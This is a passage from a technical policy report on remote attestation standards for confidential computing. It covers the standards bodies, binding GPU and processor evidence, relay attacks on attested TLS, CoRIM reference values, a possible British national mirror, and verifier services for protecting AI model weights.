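The Trusted Computing Group's DICE standard concerns keys and identity. A DICE device starts with a secret that the manufacturer gave only to that device. At each stage of booting, it derives a new secret from the current one and a measurement of the next piece of code. It then derives keys from these secrets, so a change to the firmware changes the keys, much as on NVIDIA's H100. The device can also put the measurements into the certificates for the keys. The certificates then serve as evidence, because a verifier that follows the certificate chain can read the firmware's versions and hashes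 from them.

The Open Compute Project, through which companies share designs for data centre hardware, has combined these standards with EAT in its *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*. The profile applies to devices such as accelerators, drives and whole systems on a chip. It requires four claims: the nonce, the debug status, the profile's identifier and the measurements. It also requires CBOR and a single signing algorithm, and the token must include the certificate for its signing key.

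The measurements use another Trusted Computing Group format, called concise evidence. Each entry can list the component's name, vendor and model alongside its version number and hash. In the profile's worked example, firmware from a fictional company, ACME, has version 1.2.3.45, security version 45 and a hash. A verifier would therefore not need the lookup table that AMD's numbered bytes require.

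The profile allows up to five private claims, but the mandatory claims alone must be enough for a verifier to judge the device's security. This guards against the fragmentation that plain EAT permits. It also slows change, since each new quantum-resistant signing algorithm will need a new profile. As in NVIDIA's report, the measurements cover only the device's own firmware and settings.

### Which body governs which layer

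| Body | Main responsibility | Overlap with other bodies |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | Roles and vocabulary, EAT, the message wrapper, and draft formats for reference values (CoRIM) and results (EAR) | The Trusted Computing Group has its own wrapper |
| Trusted Computing Group | DICE, the TPM and concise evidence | DICE certificates and concise evidence can report the same firmware facts as SPDM blocks |
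| DMTF | SPDM, the protocol between components | SPDM's measurement blocks are an evidence format as well as part of a protocol |
| Open Compute Project | A profile of EAT for data centre devices | The profile depends on formats that the IETF and the Trusted Computing Group control |

A single token can involve standards from all four bodies. The IETF defines the outer token, the Open Compute Project specifies its claims, and the Trusted Computing Group defines the measurements inside. A device can sign the token with a DICE key and send it in a message using DMTF's SPDM protocol.

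Overlaps between the formats create extra work. The Trusted Computing Group's wrapper has almost the same name as the IETF's but supports only part of the IETF design and cannot hold a collection. *Attestation*, the specification for the open firmware project OpenPRoT, lists four kinds of evidence that the firmware can produce: an EAT in the Open Compute Project's profile, DICE certificates, standalone concise evidence and SPDM measurement blocks. A single vendor's products can vary just as much. *Intel profile* (2025), a draft submitted to the IETF, covers Intel products that use TDX, its older SGX technology, DICE or SPDM.

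No single body could therefore deliver the consortium's proposal. If the British government funded research on a common format, the researchers would need to work with at least the IETF and the Trusted Computing Group, and also with DMTF if the format covered GPUs.

### Who produces standard evidence today

Sadri Sinaki and colleagues found that the main TEEs in servers do not produce EATs natively. Of the four names on the consortium's list, only Arm has specified an EAT as its native evidence, and its technology is the least mature. OpenPRoT's firmware produces a standard token, but it runs on a separate chip that attests to the platform, and the token does not replace the processor's evidence about a confidential virtual machine.

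Arm sells designs for others to implement, so it has a commercial need for clear public documents. In *Move fast, make shit*, deeglaze, a confidential computing engineer at Google, writes that Arm is the only company to have documented the whole process adequately. Other companies have less reason to cooperate. The post argues that business managers see standards as turning a platform into a commodity, and that firms build incompatible attestation services to stand out. This is one engineer's opinion, but it fits the pattern of adoption and suggests that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA may need pressure from customers as well as a finished standard.

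Some of the standards are also unfinished. In late November 2026, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*, the IETF working group's list of documents, showed EAT and the wrapper as published standards. The rules for translating evidence, the result format and CoRIM were still drafts. Arm's token and the Intel profile were at an earlier stage, as drafts the working group had not adopted.

### The case against waiting

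Standards of this kind take years to complete. Mandyam, Lundblade and colleagues (2021) posted version 10 of the draft *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* in June 2021. The IETF's steering group approved version 29 in July 2024, according to the IESG's *Protocol Action* (2024), and publication took another nine months. The wrapper is much simpler, but an early draft was on its fifth revision in November 2023, more than two and a half years before publication.

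Vendors then have to implement a standard, and customers have to install the update or buy new machines. A British scheme that accepted only evidence in a standard format would currently exclude the AMD, Intel and NVIDIA hardware that AI developers use. But any temporary alternative would give someone a reason to keep it.

GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, held a workshop on this problem with speakers from organisations including the IETF, the Trusted Computing Group, Arm and JPMorgan Chase. In *Scaling Remote Attestation*, O'Donoghue reports growing support there for the IETF's architecture as a common foundation. But older mechanisms are deeply embedded, and companies with urgent needs have built solutions ahead of the standards, so participants expected old and new formats to coexist for some time. O'Donoghue co-wrote EAT and presents GlobalPlatform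 as well placed to manage the transition, so the optimism about convergence calls for some caution. The expectation of coexistence is more persuasive, since someone invested in the new standards has less reason to exaggerate how long the older formats will last.

A British pilot could plan for this mixture by immediately requiring the IETF's wrapper between key servers and verifiers, publishing its own translation rules for existing chips, and asking for a named EAT profile when the government buys new hardware.

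In OpenPRoT's design, the built-in verifier reads tokens in the Open Compute Project's profile directly and uses plugins for older or proprietary formats. Each plugin has to do everything from parsing the evidence to applying the policy, so every device that keeps its own format takes nearly as much work to support as it does now.

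## Tying the processor, the accelerators and the connection together

An AI server has at least two chips to attest, a processor and a GPU. A verifier can receive a valid report from each even if the chips are in different buildings, because neither report normally identifies the other chip. Composite attestation addresses this problem by treating several components as one system. The developer also has to send the decryption key over a network, and the connection might end at a different machine from the one that produced the reports. Attested versions of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, address this second problem.

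### What connects a GPU to a processor

Suppose a dishonest data centre operator runs the developer's confidential virtual machine on a genuine Intel processor but attaches a GPU with its protection switched off. The operator also owns a properly protected H100 in another server. When the verifier sends a nonce, the operator passes it to the H100, which signs a fresh and genuine report. If the verifier checks only that the processor's report and the GPU's report are each valid, the developer releases the key and the weights end up on the unprotected GPU.

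Sending the same nonce to both chips would stop the operator from combining a new processor quote with an old GPU report, but the operator could still send that nonce to two servers and combine the quote from one with the GPU report from the other.

The virtual machine therefore needs an authenticated session with its own GPU. The GPU driver runs inside the virtual machine and uses SPDM to agree on session keys with the GPU. If the GPU authenticates that exchange with the key that signs its attestation report, the driver can confirm that it is connected to the GPU that the report describes, and no other GPU can decrypt what the driver sends.

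The verifier is outside the machine and can't see this session, so it also needs a link between the two reports. For example, software in the virtual machine can hash the GPU's report and put the hash in the free data field of the processor's quote. The signature on the quote then covers both reports. The verifier must still check the measurements of that software, because a tampered driver could open a session with one GPU and hash the report of another.

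### A test on Google Cloud

The security company CENSUS built such a chain by hand. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes its test on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and H100 GPUs. Intel's verification service offered a composite check of the virtual machine and the GPU, but compatibility problems stopped it from working on Google Cloud at the time.

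In CENSUS's design, the client sent a nonce to a server program in the virtual machine. The program created a key pair and a certificate, and requested a TDX quote containing the nonce and the certificate's hash. The client checked the quote, then opened an encrypted connection and confirmed that the program presented the same certificate. The program then generated a second nonce and checked that the GPU was in confidential mode, out of development mode and ready for work. It obtained the GPU's attestation and passed the resulting token to the client. The client checked this token with NVIDIA's verification service, then uploaded its workload through the same program.

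The client never challenged the GPU directly. It relied on the server program to choose the second nonce and to query the GPU that would do the work. This is reasonable only if the quote's measurements cover both the program and the driver. CENSUS found that the GPU's report contains hashes of the firmware that the driver loads but does not verify the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere with the SPDM session, so CENSUS recommends checking the driver through the processor's side of the attestation, for example with a file system that detects changes. The GPU's report also omitted its "ready" state, so the client had to rely on the server program for that.

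### A draft profile for TDX and NVIDIA GPUs

Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have since proposed a standard way to report the outcome of such checks. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) covers a TDX virtual machine with one or more confidential GPUs. It standardises the attestation result but not the evidence, so the chips keep their own evidence formats. A verifier combines its findings in one signed token, with a sub-report for each component.

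| Sub-report | What it covers | Examples of its contents | Company behind its profile in the sample token |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDX | The processor and Intel's TDX firmware | Measurements, debug setting, whether Intel considers the firmware current | Intel |
| Guest | The software that started in the virtual machine | Secure boot, debuggers, operating system version | Microsoft |
| GPU (one for each GPU) | The GPU and its firmware | Certificate checks, comparison with NVIDIA's reference values | NVIDIA |

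The token also has an overall status, which the drafters currently prefer to set to the lowest status of any component. The token can include a public key from the virtual machine, which the developer can use to encrypt the secret for that machine.

The profile treats trust as all-or-nothing. A developer should release a secret only when the verifier has established that every component is trustworthy and bound to the others. The profile cannot express that a machine is suitable for some data but not for the most sensitive data, or that one of its eight GPUs has failed the check and the other seven are usable.

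The draft includes an optional claim for the binding, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown", but does not define what a verifier must check before writing "true". One verifier might compare nonces while another confirms that the GPU in the report holds the session keys, and their tokens would look the same. A national scheme that adopted the profile would have to make the claim mandatory and define the test for "true".

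The sample token in the draft has an overall status of "affirming", the passing grade, although its TDX sub-report describes the platform as out of date and lists two Intel security advisories. The GPU sub-report also passes, even though the verifier found no reference values for the GPU's fuses and some of its firmware. The values are only illustrative, but they show that the format permits a passing overall status alongside these problems. Software that reads only the overall status could therefore release a key to a machine with known flaws.

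The profile covers only Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which leaves out AMD and every other cloud provider. The drafters may intend to broaden it, since many guest claims that began with "azurevm" in the version Kostal and colleagues posted in May 2026 begin with "tpm" in the July version. But the July version still has a claim for compliance with Microsoft's own baseline. The May version was an individual submission that no IETF working group had adopted.

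The set of components must also stay fixed after the machine starts. The token describes the machine only as it was when the verifier collected the evidence, so the platform has to prevent anyone from adding a GPU later. The profile assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection between GPUs.

### Device assignment

Device assignment gives a virtual machine direct control of a device such as a GPU or a network card. The NVIDIA GPUs tested in *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) cannot read a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts data into a shared staging area and the GPU copies it from there. This slows transfers to the GPU, which on the B300 fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second within a single program context.

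A newer industry protocol, TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), is meant to create a trusted path between the virtual machine and the device. An accepted device could then access private memory directly, which makes it more important for the virtual machine to attest the right device first. Mainstream software did not yet support TDISP at the time of the study.

Kostal and colleagues' profile anticipates the change with a claim that records why a GPU is being attested. A GPU can attest itself to the data centre's management system, to a virtual machine that uses the staging area, or to a virtual machine that uses TDISP. The claim stops a result obtained for one purpose from being used for another. A separate IETF proposal, an EAT profile for device assignment, would standardise the evidence itself, so that a verifier outside the machine could read what an assigned device reported.

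### The fabric between GPUs

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data constantly. In NVIDIA's larger servers, switch chips route the NVLink traffic between the GPUs. The GPUs, links and switches form the fabric.

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can encrypt traffic over NVLink. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput in confidential mode on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%. Asad and Grunseid measured only performance and assumed the system was secure, but their results suggest that lost performance is no longer a strong reason to forbid confidential sharing over NVLink.

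Forbidding NVLink also makes communication between GPUs much slower. Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes per second between two B300 GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. With NVLink disabled, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs fell back to a network path that carried about 10 megabytes per second. A developer who needs to split a model across GPUs would have little use for a composite result that excludes NVLink.

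Attestation still lags behind the encryption, however. A cloud provider can divide a B300 server's eight GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight for different customers. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager software, which runs on the host, sets up these groups and programs the switches before a customer's virtual machine starts. The customer can verify the processor's evidence and each GPU's report, and can see the health and layout of the links from inside the virtual machine. Yin and Wang found that the customer cannot attest Fabric Manager, its configuration or the switches' routing tables, which determine where traffic can go.

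The Fabric Manager therefore puts some of the host's software back into the trusted computing base. The customer has no signed proof that the links lead only to its own GPUs, although encryption should limit what anyone could learn from misdirected traffic, and Yin and Wang did not demonstrate an attack. Ordinary faults matter too. Out-of-date information in the Fabric Manager blocked their test of all eight GPUs in one virtual machine. They had the server for a limited time and ran most measurements once, so the speeds they report are less certain than their account of what a customer can attest.

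They suggest running the Fabric Manager in its own virtual machine that customers could attest, and signing the routing tables. NVIDIA and the cloud providers would have to do most of this work. Until they do, no common report format could include the missing information, because nothing in the server produces it as evidence.

The gap widens in a large AI cluster, where a training run can use thousands of GPUs in many servers. Each server has its own fabric, and another network connects the servers. Neither Blackwell study measured that network. A verifier could therefore collect a valid report from every processor and GPU in a cluster and still be unable to establish how they were connected. The British call for information listed monitoring such links separately from attestation.

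### Tying evidence to the network connection

The developer's computer and the rented machine begin a TLS connection with a handshake. They exchange public values, use them to calculate a secret that only they share, and derive their encryption keys from it. The rented machine normally presents a certificate that proves its name. In attested TLS, it presents attestation evidence alongside or instead of the usual certificate.

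This combination is open to two kinds of attack. In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects a connection meant for one provider to a compromised machine elsewhere. According to the IETF draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), the attacker needs control of the network and the attestation key of any machine in the world. The attack works because evidence can pass verification without showing whose machine produced it. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found this weakness in Intel's RA-TLS protocol and in a draft IETF protocol. Both send evidence in place of the usual certificate, so the developer can verify the machine's state but not its name.

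In a relay attack, the evidence comes from a genuine, healthy machine, but the encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), from a group led by TU Dresden, examines seven methods of preventing this during the handshake by binding the evidence to the connection. Each method puts something from the connection into the signed evidence, such as a random number from the client, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, or a combination of these. The researchers modelled the methods in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical description of a protocol, and found that all seven failed.

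The seven methods failed against relay attacks, although SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) presents the research as a finding about diversion. The researchers started from a model in which they had already fixed diversion, to show that relay attacks remained.

The methods do not tie the evidence to the secret that the two ends of the connection share. The evidence can therefore prove that a genuine machine created a certain public key, but not that the same machine holds the encryption keys for the current connection. A common evidence format would not fix this, because the fault is in how a protocol uses the evidence. CENSUS's hand-built chain on Google Cloud also depended on the certificate's private key never leaving the virtual machine.

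### Affected products and the severity of the flaw

The researchers told the first vendor, the maker of Cocos AI, in October 2025. Cocos AI is a system for running AI workloads on confidential virtual machines, and its flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026. The public record lists only Cocos AI, but the same weakness affected Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta's Private Processing (which handles AI requests from WhatsApp), products from Privasys and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium. The consortium's code was archived in July. In September, Privasys moved to a different design, while Sardar and colleagues judged that Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable.

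To exploit the flaw, an attacker must first extract the temporary private key that the machine uses for TLS, through physical access, a side channel or a flaw in how the processor executes code, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*. *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), in the OSV vulnerability database, gives a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and rates the attack as highly complex. Sardar and colleagues point out that Heartbleed, a notorious TLS bug from 2014, had the same score. The comparison makes the flaw look more dangerous than it is, because attackers could exploit Heartbleed remotely without first compromising the machine.

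In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina largely accept the criticism. They argue that their protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the TEE, but concede that its security depends entirely on this assumption. Researchers have extracted secrets from TEEs before, so a scheme for protecting valuable model weights should not rely on that assumption. The developers also note that the security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's system without finding the relay attack. Sardar and colleagues attribute such misses to reviews without formal analysis, which suggests that a British scheme should require both a code review and a mathematical model of any protocol it adopts.

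Two more advisories for Cocos AI followed in August, each with a severity score of 9.1. One concerned its code for checking Intel evidence and the other its code for checking AMD evidence. A shared format could reduce this kind of error because developers would write fewer separate checks.

### The IETF's response

One vulnerable IETF protocol was withdrawn by its drafters in July 2026. The IETF already had a working group on the problem, SEAT, whose members disagree about when attestation should happen.

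In slides from the same month, *Intra-handshake.fail*, Sardar (2026) argued that attestation during the handshake is unsuitable for standardisation. Muhammad Usama Sardar has a stake in the alternative, which he and Tirumaleswar Reddy presented in March (Usama and Tiru, 2026). Their design finishes an ordinary TLS handshake, then sends the evidence over the encrypted connection. The vendors' own advisories support the finding that existing products were vulnerable, but they do not settle whether every form of attestation during the handshake must be abandoned.

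Sardar and colleagues have proposed a repair. Miladinovic and colleagues describe it as a change to one handshake message that would tie the evidence to the keys protecting the handshake, but not to the keys protecting the data that follows. The repair may be hard to standardise because the IETF set up SEAT on the condition that it would not modify TLS itself.

Attestation after the handshake also has a drawback, since the two sides can exchange data before the check is complete. That hardly matters for releasing a key, because the developer's computer can wait for the result before sending anything secret.

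In March, the chairs of the IETF's SEAT working group planned to adopt a document on use cases first and then compare the proposed solutions against it, according to the minutes of the *SEAT Working Group meeting*. By late September, the group had adopted only the use cases document, according to its document list, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*. The two rival designs were still individual drafts, and both had new versions that month.

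Other researchers have proposed protections that would not need a new version of TLS. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) binds the evidence to the public value that the server generates for the current handshake. A monitor inside the virtual machine confirms that the value came from an active local connection. Because the value is public, the method relies on the attested kernel and TLS software to keep the matching secret inside the machine. Sardar and colleagues argue that a binding must include the shared secret itself, so they would probably consider this method too weak.

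Sakurai's approach is instead to prove that the machine belongs to an organisation that keeps attackers away from its hardware. A diverted connection would then fail unless it reached another of that organisation's machines, and an attacker would find it much harder to extract the key needed for a relay. This would suit a national scheme that already keeps a list of approved data centres. It would give less protection against theft of the key through software or by someone working in one of those data centres.

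## Who supplies the values that evidence is checked against

A verifier would need reference values and endorsements even if AMD, Intel, NVIDIA and Arm's licensees all adopted one evidence format. The common format would let it read the hash and security version of a machine's firmware. But it couldn't tell from these alone whether the hash belonged to the vendor's firmware or an attacker's, or whether that version had a known flaw.

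Most reference values and endorsements come from the company that made the chip, which wrote the firmware and knows which keys its chips hold. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft IETF format for this data, says that ideally only the company that knows most about a component should supply its values. An AI server has parts from many companies, so a verifier would have to collect values from all of them.

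### What the chip vendors publish

AMD and Intel issue certificates for individual chips, Intel also provides version statuses, and NVIDIA publishes files of expected measurements and runs a revocation service. A verifier that accepts all three vendors therefore needs separate code for each one, both to fetch this data and to read the evidence.

A verifier can keep copies of most of this data, but some copies go out of date much faster than others.

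| Data | When it changes | Effect of a missing or old copy |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's root certificate | Rarely | Without it, the verifier cannot check any of that vendor's chips |
| Certificate for one chip's key (AMD, Intel) | When the chip's firmware gets a security update | The verifier cannot link the chip's signature to the vendor |
| Expected measurements for a release (NVIDIA) | With each new release | The verifier does not recognise the new release |
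| Status of firmware versions (Intel) | When Intel publishes a fix | The verifier passes machines with known flaws |
| Revocation data | When a vendor withdraws a certificate | The verifier accepts a key that the vendor has disowned |

A chip's certificate stays useful as long as the chip runs the same firmware. Anyone can deliver the certificate, because the vendor has signed it. For example, faasm's *snpguest*, a command-line tool for AMD's confidential virtual machines, can request the whole certificate chain from the host's memory. The virtual machine can use this chain without trusting the host, because the host can't forge AMD's signature.

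Status and revocation data are harder to copy safely, since a verifier uses them to learn what has changed. A month-old copy can have a valid signature and still omit a flaw that the vendor disclosed last week.

If a vendor's service went down, a verifier could still check machines whose certificates it already had, but not new chips. It might also be unable to check an AMD chip that had just installed a security update, because the update gives the chip a new signing key. AMD lets the host avoid this by temporarily reporting the older version.

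Revocation is harder to handle when the vendor's service is down. If the verifier refuses every machine until the service returns, the outage stops every AI service that needs a key. If it relies on the last data it received, an attacker who can block its connection to the vendor can keep using a revoked key. The verifier's owner could accept revocation data up to a fixed age, such as one day, which would limit both problems but not remove them.

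### CoRIM, a draft common format

A Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, or CoRIM, is a file that describes the state a component should be in. It uses CBOR, the same encoding as Arm's token. One part can describe hardware and firmware, another software, and a third can list which descriptions are currently active. The file can also include a validity period and the addresses of related files.

A CoRIM manifest can specify the exact hash a verifier should accept or the minimum security version. Like EAT, CoRIM uses profiles to adapt to particular products. A verifier that doesn't recognise a manifest's profile must reject the whole manifest, which is safer than EAT's default of ignoring unfamiliar claims.

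Birkholz and colleagues also describe how a verifier should use the file:

1. The verifier lists the claims in the device's evidence and records that the device made them.
2. It compares the claims with the manufacturer's reference values. Where one matches, it records that the manufacturer agrees.
3. If the claims meet conditions that the manufacturer has set, the verifier adds facts that the evidence did not contain, such as a certification for that firmware version.
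4. The verifier's policy determines whose statements count.

A government could use this record of who vouched for each claim. The creator of a CoRIM must sign it, but other organisations may sign it too. The National Cyber Security Centre could countersign manifests for firmware it had assessed, and British verifiers could require both signatures. The vendor would not have to change its data.

The format is close to completion but has had little independent use. Version 12, from November 2026, is 163 pages long. Since October 2025 the draft has been in working-group last call, the group's final round of comments before it sends a draft to the IETF's leadership. The group had planned to split the draft by March 2026 to make it more readable, but version 12 is still a single document.

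Michael Richardson, who is guiding Birkholz and colleagues' draft through the process, wrote in August 2025 that the people who had implemented it were "pretty much all document authors". The main implementation is Veraison, an open-source project within the Confidential Computing Consortium. Richardson called the specification needed and well designed but complex, and thought it would benefit from another implementation. Until outsiders build one, there will be little evidence that two teams would interpret the 163-page draft the same way.

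### The Intel and Arm profiles

A component often has several acceptable states, so *Intel Profile for Remote Attestation* (Beaney, Chinchilla and colleagues, 2026) adds rules for numeric comparisons, sets of acceptable hashes, and masks that specify which bits the verifier should ignore. It also adds fields for a TCB's status, its date and the security advisories that apply to it. Intel could use these to publish in CoRIM the judgements it now publishes in its own format.

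The Intel profile also guards against missing evidence. A compromised machine might leave out the report from one of its components, and a verifier that checked only the reports it received would not notice. Under the profile, the manifest covers every component that should produce evidence, so the verifier can tell if a report is missing.

*A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (Deshpande and Fossati, 2026) attaches each set of firmware values to a platform design and each public key to an individual machine. One record must describe all of a platform's firmware measurements, so a manufacturer that updates a single component has to issue a complete new record. A manufacturer that uses raw keys would also have to supply a key record for every machine it sells.

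Both profiles were still individual drafts in late November 2026, according to the IETF's list, and the May version of Intel's was due to expire on 29 November. The draft profile for AMD's report came from Glaze at Google, so AMD has not committed to publishing its data that way. The list had no profile for NVIDIA's GPUs, although one CoRIM author now lists NVIDIA as an employer.

### CoSERV, a draft query protocol

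CoRIM standardises the file but not the way a verifier obtains it. *Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values*, or CoSERV (Howard, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), proposes a common query. The verifier requests one type of data (trust anchors, reference values or other endorsements) for a product model, an individual device or a group of devices. If a chip's signing key depends on its firmware version, as AMD's does, the query must also include the version.

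The response contains the original query, the data and an expiry time, after which the verifier must not use any of it. Including the query lets the verifier detect when a cache has returned the answer to a different query. The expiry time cannot be later than the end of the manifest's validity period.

Queries contain no timestamps, so two verifiers that want the same data send identical bytes, and an ordinary web cache can answer the second query. In the draft's example, a verifier may keep a response for ten minutes and a shared cache may keep it for an hour. The shared cache can reasonably keep responses longer because the publisher may be able to order that cache to delete an entry after an unexpected revocation.

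Pardue (2026), in *Early Review of draft-ietf-rats-coserv-07*, judged the July version "Not ready", mainly because of response caching. A cache responds faster if someone has already made the same query, so an outsider who knew or guessed a machine's identifier could time the response to learn whether anyone had recently checked that machine. Pardue suggests keeping responses about individual devices out of shared caches. That would be a real drawback for AMD and Arm chips, whose verification keys are specific to each machine. Pardue also notes that a web cache may choose its own lifetime for a response if the server doesn't set one. A verifier could then accept an expired response unless it enforces the expiry time inside the response.

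The working group adopted CoSERV in September 2025, according to the draft's history, and posted an eighth revision in October 2026. The July version listed only a proof of concept, again in Veraison. An AMD employee co-wrote the protocol, but that doesn't mean AMD will offer the service.

### One update, two verdicts

Even with a common format and protocol, two verifiers can disagree about the same machine. Suppose that on 1 June a processor vendor publishes a security fix that raises its firmware's security version from 7 to 8, along with a new manifest that sets the minimum version to 8. A cloud provider needs two weeks to install the fix because it must move its customers' virtual machines first.

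A bank's verifier applies the new minimum immediately, while a university's verifier still accepts version 7 for a 30-day grace period.

| Date | Firmware on the server | Bank's verifier | University's verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May | 7 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 June | 7 | Fail | Pass |
| 15 June | 8 | Pass | Pass |
| 1 July, if the provider never installs the fix | 7 | Fail | Fail |

On 2 June, both verifiers have the same vendor manifest and genuine evidence from the same chip, and neither has made a mistake. They disagree because their owners wrote different policies. The bank avoids a known flaw but loses the use of the server for two weeks. The university continues to work while attackers can study the fix to find the flaw.

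A hospital's verifier that still had May's manifest in its cache would also pass the machine on 2 June, and would keep passing version 7 until that manifest expired. Its result could look identical to the university's, although nobody at the hospital had decided to accept the risk.

If the vendor identifies firmware by hash instead of by version, an old manifest has the opposite effect. The hospital's verifier would pass the machine while it was vulnerable and reject it on 15 June, because the patched firmware's hash would not be on the list. The vendor can prevent this by publishing the new hash days before the update, but verifiers have to fetch it in time.

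A national scheme could set one grace period for everyone, or it could let each organisation choose its own, provided that every result includes the firmware version, the manifest's date and any grace period applied. A single period for all flaws would be crude, because a minor bug might justify a month's delay while a flaw that exposes attestation keys might justify none. The advisory and date fields in Intel's profile would give a verifier much of the information it needs to vary the period by severity.

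The vendor could also set the grace period itself. In the March 2025 version of the Intel profile, Beaney, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) included a comparison operator that tested whether a date fell within a grace period. The May 2026 version no longer lists this operator. With such a rule in the manifest, the bank and the university would have reached the same verdict, but a foreign company would have decided how long British organisations accept a known flaw.

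### Operating systems, drivers and model files

The chip vendor can't supply values for most of the software that runs on its chips. In a cloud, the provider usually supplies the virtual firmware that starts a confidential virtual machine, so the customer needs the provider's reference value for it. The operating system's values can come from the company that distributes it. But a customer who changes the kernel or its settings produces a new hash and has to supply that value.

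NVIDIA publishes the GPU driver, but the processor's attestation has to cover it. So whoever builds the virtual machine image must record which driver it contains and include that driver in the approved measurements.

The developer is the natural supplier of reference values for model weights because only the developer knows which file it meant to release. It can hash the file, sign the hash and publish it in a CoRIM or any other signed format. Anyone who fine-tunes the model or compresses its weights produces a different file and has to publish a new value. A company that deploys five versions of a model would need five values and a way to withdraw the old ones.

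Standards for this layer are at an early stage. In November 2026, the IETF's list included a new individual draft on attesting which model an AI service has loaded. The British call for information asked for evidence about model weights and agent components. Britain depends less on chip vendors here, because British developers could publish the values for their own models and software.

### What a national mirror could do

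AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are American companies. Arm is British, but the firms that build chips from its designs would supply many of the values and keys. If a vendor withdrew its service from the UK, by choice or under a government order, British verifiers would gradually lose the ability to check its chips.

The UK could reduce this dependence with a national mirror, a service that collects data from all the vendors and keeps copies in the country. Such a service, which Howard and colleagues call an aggregator, can fetch data through each vendor's existing protocol and convert it into CoSERV responses, so British verifiers could use one interface before any vendor adopted the standard. The mirror would also keep working during a vendor's outage until its copies of that vendor's data expired.

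CoSERV lets a verifier trust the aggregator's combined data alone or also request the original files with the vendors' signatures intact. A British scheme should request the signed originals for anything important. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the aggregator could approve any firmware for the whole sector. Howard and colleagues warn that an aggregator can become a single point of failure and that a malicious one might try to impersonate the vendors.

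The mirror's operator would also see every query, and could work out from them what hardware a company uses and how often the company checks it. AMD can already learn something similar when a verifier requests a chip's certificate, so the mirror would partly move this knowledge from a foreign vendor to a British operator, which AI companies might not prefer.

A mirror can only copy what a vendor has published. If AMD stopped issuing certificates, a mirror could go on supplying the ones it held, and machines with unchanged firmware would still pass. But once a machine installed a security update, its chip would sign with a new key, and the mirror would have no certificate for that key unless it had fetched one in advance. Without that certificate, operators would have to either leave known flaws unpatched or run machines that could not be verified as genuine. If Intel stopped publishing its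 judgements about which versions were safe, a mirror would have only the old ones, and it could not extend them without overriding Intel's expiry date.

The government could fill part of this gap by publishing its own reference values. It could measure firmware on machines it had inspected, sign the hashes and tell British verifiers to accept them. This would let verifiers recognise the same firmware elsewhere, though without source code the government would know little about what the firmware did.

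It could not replace the manufacturer's endorsement of a key in the same way, because an outsider who sees only a public key can't tell whether the matching private key is inside a chip or in a file on an attacker's computer. A machine's owner can add a statement of ownership. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) gives a draft format for such statements, but they rely on the hardware identity that the Intel platform attests.

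The UK would need an agreement with each vendor, as well as a mirror, to get new certificates and status data. When the government buys AI hardware, it could require the vendor to supply them for the expected life of the machines and to give notice before ending the service. A contract would not override an American export order, but it would protect against a vendor that chose to stop supporting an old product.

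## Verifiers and the results they issue

A verifier that has each vendor's certificates and reference values can check evidence in the format each chip already produces, so the chips don't have to change. If verifiers agree on what a result contains, the developer's key server could receive the same kind of result for an AMD processor, an Intel processor or an NVIDIA GPU. Open-source projects, chip vendors and cloud providers already offer verifiers, and two IETF drafts define a common result.

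### Who runs the verifiers

Two open-source verifiers, Veraison and Trustee, read evidence from several vendors. Both need a separate piece of code for each platform, and Trustee has 11 of these. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues point out that the projects duplicate work, since each has its own code for AMD's reports and Arm's tokens.

The two also differ in how much of the verifier a bug can affect. Trustee runs its platform code inside the verifier's own process, along with large libraries such as OpenSSL, whose certificate parser has had flaws that let attackers run their own code. Veraison runs each plugin as a separate process, which gives a faulty plugin less access to the rest of the verifier.

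Chip vendors and cloud providers run verifiers as online services.

| Verifier | Who runs it | What it accepts | Whom its user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veraison | Anyone who installs it | Any platform with a plugin, including AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA | The operator and the plugins' developers |
| Trustee | Anyone who installs it | 11 kinds of evidence, including AMD and Intel evidence in Azure's wrapper | The operator and the developers of all 11 pieces of code |
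| Intel Trust Authority | Intel | A fixed set of platforms | Intel |
| NVIDIA's verification service | NVIDIA | NVIDIA GPUs | NVIDIA |
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft services | The cloud provider | Mainly the provider's own platform | The cloud provider |

A developer who asks Intel to check an Intel chip is relying on a company it already has to trust. Using a cloud provider's verification service is harder to justify, because the provider is judging its own machines, and a false pass would release the key to the administrators the TEE is meant to keep out. A bank that worries mainly about other customers of the same cloud might accept this, but a developer protecting valuable weights from the provider should not.

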